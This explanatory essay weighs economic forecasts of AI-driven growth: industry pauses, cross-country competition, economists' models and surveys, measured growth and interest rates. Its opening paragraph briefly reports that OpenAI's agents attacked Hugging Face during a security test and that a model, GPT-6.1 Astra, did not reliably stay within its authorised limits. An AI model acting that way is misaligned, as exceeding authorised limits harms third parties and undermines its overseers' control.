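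AI companies chose to delay some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned training run. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused the training of its latest models in late September. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

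Some executives also called for a general slowdown. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and international cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that companies needed to pace development. But President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

The pauses show that companies will sometimes accept a delay, even with competitors close behind. But the completed pauses lasted only weeks, and they affected the development of new models more than the use of existing ones. A pause of two months each year would reduce progress by about a sixth, which is far too little to cut growth from 30% to 3%.

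Erdil and Besiroglu give a reason why such pauses might become longer. An owner has an interest in holding back an AI system that is too unreliable to use safely, and needs no agreement with rivals to do so. GPT-6.1 Astra may be an example. This restraint would end when developers made the systems reliable or became willing to take the risk.

### If one country refuses to wait

Competition is the main reason to doubt that any of these factors could slow adoption for long. For example, a country with 1% of world output, about the Netherlands' share, might adopt AI freely and grow by 30% a year while the rest of the world restricts AI and grows by 3%.

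| Year | Adopter's share of world output | World growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 9% | 5.5% |
| 15 | 25% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 52% | 17% |
| 30 | 92% | 28% |

Starting with 1% of world output, the adopter matches the rest of the world combined in about 20 years, and world growth passes 20% two years later. Restrictions covering 99% of the world economy would therefore delay 20% world growth by only about 22 years. If the adopter started with 10% of world output, it would match the rest of the world in a little over nine years. A constraint on adoption would have to be nearly global to prevent high growth rather than delay it.

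The arithmetic holds only if a small country could keep growing by 30% a year on its own, which becomes less plausible as it grows. After 20 years its economy would be 190 times its original size, or almost twice today's world output. If imported metals, fuel and parts cost a tenth of its output, it would need to buy about 1% of everything the rest of the world made after 10 years, and more than 10% after 20. Foreign mines and factories growing by 3% a year could probably not meet that demand.

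The country would also have to pay for those imports. If it offered foreigners thirty times as many products while their incomes grew slowly, the prices of its exports would fall. It could reduce these problems by recycling, mining its own land and sea floor, or investing abroad. But foreign governments might refuse the investment, and a small country with few minerals could run into limits long before it overtook the rest of the world.

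Other countries could impose an embargo on a country that was growing rapidly through AI. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the equipment for producing them, so an embargo could hurt badly in the early years. It would work less well once the country could make its own chips and equipment. The countries imposing the embargo would also have to resist the temptation to sell to a very rich customer or copy its success.

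The most drastic response would be force. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that the leading country in AI could outgrow everyone else, but only if it tried hard to. The post sets aside possible military intervention by other countries. A commenter on the LessWrong copy thinks even a small nation could do it with a head start of years, or perhaps months, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. But a government that expected a neighbour to dominate the world within twenty years would have a powerful motive to attack or impose such an embargo.

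Competition between countries weakens laws against using AI much more than it weakens people's preference for humans. A country that allows AI judges may gain an advantage over one that bans them, but a country with excellent AI therapists will have few customers for them if patients everywhere want human therapists. That country could still overtake the others by producing more steel, energy and weapons, which might matter more for its power than for its measured GDP.

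In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the argument from competition to the writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who claimed in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first. They point out that this belief creates the competitive pressure it describes, because a government that expects its rivals to race will want to race too. In a small example from February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

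## Economists' forecasts and the growth measured so far

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). In the article's comparison of two economists, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years, while Anton Korinek has published scenarios in which GDP grows by 18% a year. Acemoglu's gain is about 0.07 percentage points a year, while growth of 18% is about 16 points above normal, more than 200 times as much. The article gives the difference as 25-fold because it compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with Korinek's yearly rate.

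Acemoglu and Korinek were answering different questions. Acemoglu estimated the economic value of AI much like that of 2023 once firms had adopted it, while Korinek's highest-growth scenarios describe an economy in which machines can do all human work.

### Counting tasks and savings

Acemoglu's estimate, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), comes from multiplying three numbers:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × saving in labour costs × labour's share of the cost of those tasks

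He starts from a study's estimate that about 20% of American work is exposed to AI. He assumes that using AI will be profitable for just under a quarter of that work within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. In early experiments AI cut labour costs by an average of 27%, and labour makes up 57% of the cost of the affected tasks. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.27 and 0.57 gives the 0.71%.

The logic is sound for small changes. If people spend 1% of their income on something and its cost halves, they save about half a per cent of their income. Acemoglu thinks his result may be too high, because the experiments covered "easy" tasks, where anyone can see whether the work is good. Diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers depends much more on context, and it may take a long time to find out whether someone did it well. Korinek thinks tasks range gradually from easy to hard, and expects AI to keep taking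 on harder ones.

The share of tasks that AI performs limits the gain in output far more than the saving on each task does. Under the weak-link formula, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, AI that did 5% of the economy's work infinitely well would raise output by only about 5%. A forecaster who predicts a much larger gain has to assume that AI will do more kinds of work.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same approach with higher inputs in *AI and Growth* (2024), and reach a central estimate of about 0.7 points a year, ten times Acemoglu's. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports Aghion and Bunel's range as 0.5–1.3 points, depending on how widely firms adopt AI and how many tasks they can profitably automate. Aghion and Bunel expect the gain to be temporary unless AI also automates research.

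*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years, or 1.8% a year. In its experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, each year of progress in AI models cut the time a task took by 8%. If that continued for ten years, tasks would take less than half as long. The calculation also assumes that automation is profitable wherever AI can help. Acemoglu counted only the tasks that would be profitable to automate, which excluded more than three quarters of those exposed to AI. In his formula, a 20% gain would require about a 70% saving on half of all tasks.

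All of these estimates leave out AI that speeds up research or replaces workers in nearly every job. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, point out that the low forecasts consider only recent models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Acemoglu's figure may well be a reasonable estimate of what that generation of AI was worth, but it is of little use for predicting the effects of human-level AI.

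### Models in which AI keeps improving

In 2025, Ege Erdil and colleagues published GATE, a model from the research organisation Epoch AI. It calculates the share of tasks that AI will affect, whereas Acemoglu chooses that share. In the model, investors decide how much of the economy's output to spend on computing. More computing, together with better chips and software, lets AI do more tasks. This raises output, and some of the extra output pays for still more computing.

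As in Jones and Tonetti's model, the tasks that people still do hold back output. Building equipment very quickly also costs extra. Users can change the settings, including how much computing full automation would take, and growth can exceed 30% a year. The model is useful for checking what a set of beliefs about AI implies. Its results depend on the assumption, which sceptics dispute, that enough computing will eventually automate nearly every task, including physical ones.

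In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) models the US economy from 2025 to 2045 under two scenarios. In one, AI only assists people. In the other, it can work on its own at least as well as people can, and firms can add AI workers by buying more computing power. Across 1,000 runs with randomly chosen assumptions, growth averaged 2.0% a year with assistive AI and 5.8% with autonomous AI, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. A few runs with extraordinary growth pulled up that average, and the median gap was only 2.6 points.

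Growth is only 5.8% with AI that can replace any worker, mainly because many runs have few AI workers. The results depend most on how much computing each AI worker needs, which Sytsma varies a thousandfold, and on how much people invest in computing, which he varies from 0.3% to 10% of GDP. In runs where AI made up at least 90% of researchers, growth was at least 25 percentage points faster than with assistive AI by 2045. The 3.8 points are therefore an average of very different futures. Sytsma labels some of his assumptions "pure speculation". He also assumes that developers make the AI safe and that the transition costs nothing.

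Korinek and colleagues wrote scenarios for the Anthropic Institute that end in 2030, which makes them easier to check. The scenarios cover only cognitive work in the United States, and the economists attach no probabilities to them.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain in that work | 35% | 57% | 120% |
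| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The US economy last grew by 15% or more a year during the Second World War, when military production soared. In Korinek and colleagues' model, the growth comes from AI taking over almost half of today's cognitive work within a few years, so it could not last without robots. The model stops at 2030 largely because it leaves robots out.

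Faster research raises productivity by less than 1% by 2030 in every scenario, because physical work still slows research and the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. The supply of capital matters much more. GDP is 32% higher in the extreme scenario, but it would be 43% higher if investors could supply unlimited equipment at the usual rate of return, and only 21% higher if equipment were much harder to supply than the economists assume.

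| Source | Measure | Period | AI assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | US TFP | Ten years | AI of about 2023, useful in 4.6% of tasks | About 0.07 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | TFP | Ten years | Similar AI, profitable in more tasks | About 0.7 points a year |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, 2025 | Productivity | Ten years | Language models that keep improving | About 1.8% a year |
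| Sytsma, 2025 | US GDP | 2025–2045 | AI that assists people, or AI that can replace them | 2.0% or 5.8% growth a year |
| Korinek and colleagues, 2026 | US GDP | To 2030 | Three levels of AI for cognitive work | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% growth in the last year |
| Epoch AI's GATE, 2025 | GWP | Set by the user | AI that can do nearly every task, given enough computing | Can exceed 30% growth a year |

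Of these forecasts, only GATE's highest results and the fastest of Sytsma's runs reach the 20–30% growth that defines transformative AI. Most of the forecasts don't test that definition, though, because they assume much weaker AI or end before AI can do physical work.

### What economists expect from very capable AI

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They asked people with different views to make the same assumptions about AI. The survey took an average of eight hours to complete. About 3% of the experts they contacted finished it, and only two of the economists came from a group of especially prominent ones. When the researchers gave more weight to under-represented kinds of economist, the main results changed very little.

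The survey described three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of the programming jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. The economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%.

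This table gives the median forecasts of annual US GDP growth:

| | 2025–2029, all things considered | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, all things considered | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

For 2025–2029, the economists' medians were 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one.

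The figures for the 2020s are a poor test of what very capable AI would do, because AI has until the end of 2030 to reach the level described. The figures for the late 2040s are much more striking, because they cover a period at least 14 years after AI has surpassed people at most tasks, and the median economist still expects growth of only 3.5%. The median 90th-percentile forecast, the rate a respondent thinks growth has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding, was 7% among economists and 9.3% among AI experts.

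The economists most often explained their forecasts by saying that new technologies take decades to spread. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Even with rapid AI progress, they expected people to use AI in only 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. They also expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with about 62% today. They apparently imagined an economy that still needs most of its workers, either because adoption is slow or because AI that can do "most tasks" still leaves some essential ones to people.

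The economists' answers are not entirely consistent. In the rapid scenario, they expected total factor productivity (TFP) to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s and labour's share of income to fall to 45%. If capital kept pace with output, output per worker would then grow by about 5.6% a year, but their median forecast was 4.0%. The gap could be because medians from separate questions need not agree, or because investment might lag behind. Still, GDP growth of 3.5% looks low for the technology they describe. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical growth rates shown beside the questions.

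### Doubt about AI or doubt about the economy

O'Neill and colleagues think forecasts differ mainly because AI researchers expect human-level AI and most economists do not. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". The survey is evidence against this view. When all the economists assumed rapid AI progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts for 2025–2029 still ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%, compared with 2.0% to 3.0% without that assumption.

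Karger and colleagues also divided up the total variation in the economists' forecasts for those years. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from economists expecting different growth from the same AI, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how good AI would be. For the late 2040s, the last two figures were 19% and 0.3%.

This is good evidence that economists disagree about what AI would do to the economy, but much weaker evidence that their views on AI progress do not matter. Those views have little effect on the forecasts when economists expect even rapid AI to add little to growth. The middle half of economists gave rapid AI a probability between about 7% and 20%. If they all thought it would raise growth from 2.5% to 20%, that range of probabilities alone would put their average forecasts more than two percentage points apart. Because they think it would add only about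 one point, the gap is about a tenth of a point.

The scenarios are also broad. Someone who expects AI to barely surpass people by 2030 and someone who expects it to do every job better than any person would both choose "rapid", so their disagreement about AI would appear in the results as disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues think this effect was limited, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming slower progress in robotics.

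A second survey suggests that many people don't expect AI's abilities to translate into growth. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 what AI would be able to do by 2030 and how much people would use it. They put the answers of the 3,259 people who answered every question into their model, which gave median growth of 5.3% in 2030. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly about growth in the late 2020s, the median answer was 2.4%. The surveys had different respondents and covered somewhat different periods, but a gap this large probably also arises because only one of them asked people to forecast GDP.

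Published models disagree mostly because they assume different kinds of AI. Economists who assume the same AI still disagree about how quickly people would adopt it and what work would remain for them. This disagreement also explains most of the gap between the survey's 3.5% and Besiroglu's 65% chance of growth at ten times its past rate, since he too assumed AI that could do most or all human work.

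### Growth so far

World growth shows no sign of AI yet. The IMF puts growth at 3.5% for 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026, both close to the average since 1900. In the United States, which leads in developing and using AI, GDP grew by an average of 2.4% a year over the five years to 2025, according to Karger and colleagues. Those years include the 2021 rebound from the pandemic. Output per hour grew by 1.9% a year and total factor productivity by about 1.0%, which is slightly below the average that Jones and Tonetti report for US business since 1950.

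Some recent growth comes from building data centres, which adds to GDP whether or not the AI they run is useful. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). The $315 billion increase is about 1% of US GDP, which was around $30 trillion in 2025.

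The contribution to US growth must be smaller than one point because GDP excludes imports, and many of the chips and servers come from Asia. The companies also build some of their data centres abroad, and part of the increase in spending reflects higher prices. If half of the money went to imported equipment or foreign sites, about half a point would remain. Imports don't matter for the world economy, but the full increase is only about 0.3% of world output.

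This spending adds to growth only while it keeps rising. If the four companies invested $725 billion again in 2027, they would add nothing to growth that year. Investment would have to rise by $6 trillion in a single year to add 20 percentage points to US growth, so growth that fast would have to come from what AI produces.

So far people have used AI for too little work to change economy-wide figures much. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with 14% of the work in the US economy, and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. They assume it made this work between 35% and 57% more productive. In their model, that would have raised total factor productivity by roughly 0.25–0.4%. Spread over two or three years, this is 0.1–0.2 percentage points of growth a year, and statisticians often revise their growth figures by more than that.

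Current growth also cannot show which scenario is coming. The modest, substantial and extreme scenarios all start from the same use of AI in mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth this year. If its contribution doubles every year, it will be 0.2 points next year, 0.8 in three years and almost 13 in seven. If it stays at 0.1 points, growth in the first two years will look almost the same as it would with doubling.

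Future growth figures can still rule out some forecasts. If US growth is 2.5% in 2029, the extreme scenario will have been wrong about the size and timing of the change. The same figure would be much weaker evidence against a forecast of explosive growth by 2100, or one that depends on robots arriving in the 2040s.

AI Frontiers suggests indicators that might be more informative than GDP. If AI use keeps growing in regulated sectors such as healthcare, institutions are probably not a firm barrier. If research output begins to rise with spending on computing rather than with the number of researchers, AI may be automating discovery. So far, patents per researcher in the United States show no clear change.

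Its third indicator is less convincing. AI Frontiers says Acemoglu would be right if copywriters' wages fell while nurses and tradespeople stayed valuable. But in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than without AI and wages in other jobs are 34% higher, while GDP grows by 15%. A widening gap between cognitive and other wages would therefore be consistent with both very fast growth and Acemoglu's view. The size of the change and the number of jobs affected would be better evidence.

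### What interest rates would show

Investors lend money for decades at a time, so interest rates might reveal an expected acceleration before it happens. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Interest rates should then rise until enough of them are willing to lend. Economists often write this as:

real interest rate = ρ + θ × expected growth of consumption

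The real rate is the interest rate after inflation. ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). They pointed out that a high risk of extinction should also raise rates, because people who expect to die soon have little reason to save. They supported the theory with evidence that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. Because long-term real rates were low, they concluded that markets expected neither explosive growth nor an AI catastrophe within 30 years.

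Rates say less about small probabilities. Suppose investors think consumption will either grow by 2% a year for 30 years, or grow by 2% for ten years and then by 30% for twenty. In the second case they would be more than 200 times richer by the end, and a dollar repaid then would be worth almost nothing to them. With the same ρ and θ, a 30-year loan would carry these real rates:

| Probability of explosive growth | Real interest rate on a 30-year loan |
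|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 100% | 21% |

Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 2.5% in 2025. Investors who were nearly certain of explosive growth within ten years would not have lent at that rate. But a 10% chance of such growth would raise the rate by only 0.4 percentage points, and nobody could detect that increase without knowing what the rate would be in the absence of AI. The same bonds yielded less than zero in 2021, and government borrowing and central bank policy can easily explain the rise since then.

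In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US interest rates fell on average around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. If investors had taken the releases as signs of coming explosive growth, rates should have risen. The releases may instead have made investors expect less growth or think extreme outcomes less likely, but the study covers so few releases that other news could have affected the result.

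One reply to the interest-rate argument is that markets may be wrong. Few investors have thought carefully about 30% growth, and those who expect it can't easily force rates up. They could borrow for 30 years and spend the money now, but lenders limit how much anyone can borrow, and a bet against bonds can lose money for years before it pays off. Low rates are therefore weaker evidence about future growth, though still good evidence of what most investors expect.

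The formula also assumes that everyone shares in the growth. A worker who expects AI to take their job might save more, because they could need the money badly even in a very rich economy. If enough people did this, their saving could hold interest rates down even while they expected fast growth. New goods could have a similar effect. If AI were likely to offer an extra twenty healthy years for $500,000, even a wealthy person would have a strong reason to save for it.

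Companies' demand for money would push in the other direction, because a fast-growing automated economy would need vast investment. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the return on capital after wear and tear rises only from 6.5% to 8.3% while GDP grows by 15%. But their model does not yet connect growth to people's willingness to save, and they say that adding this connection could raise the return substantially.
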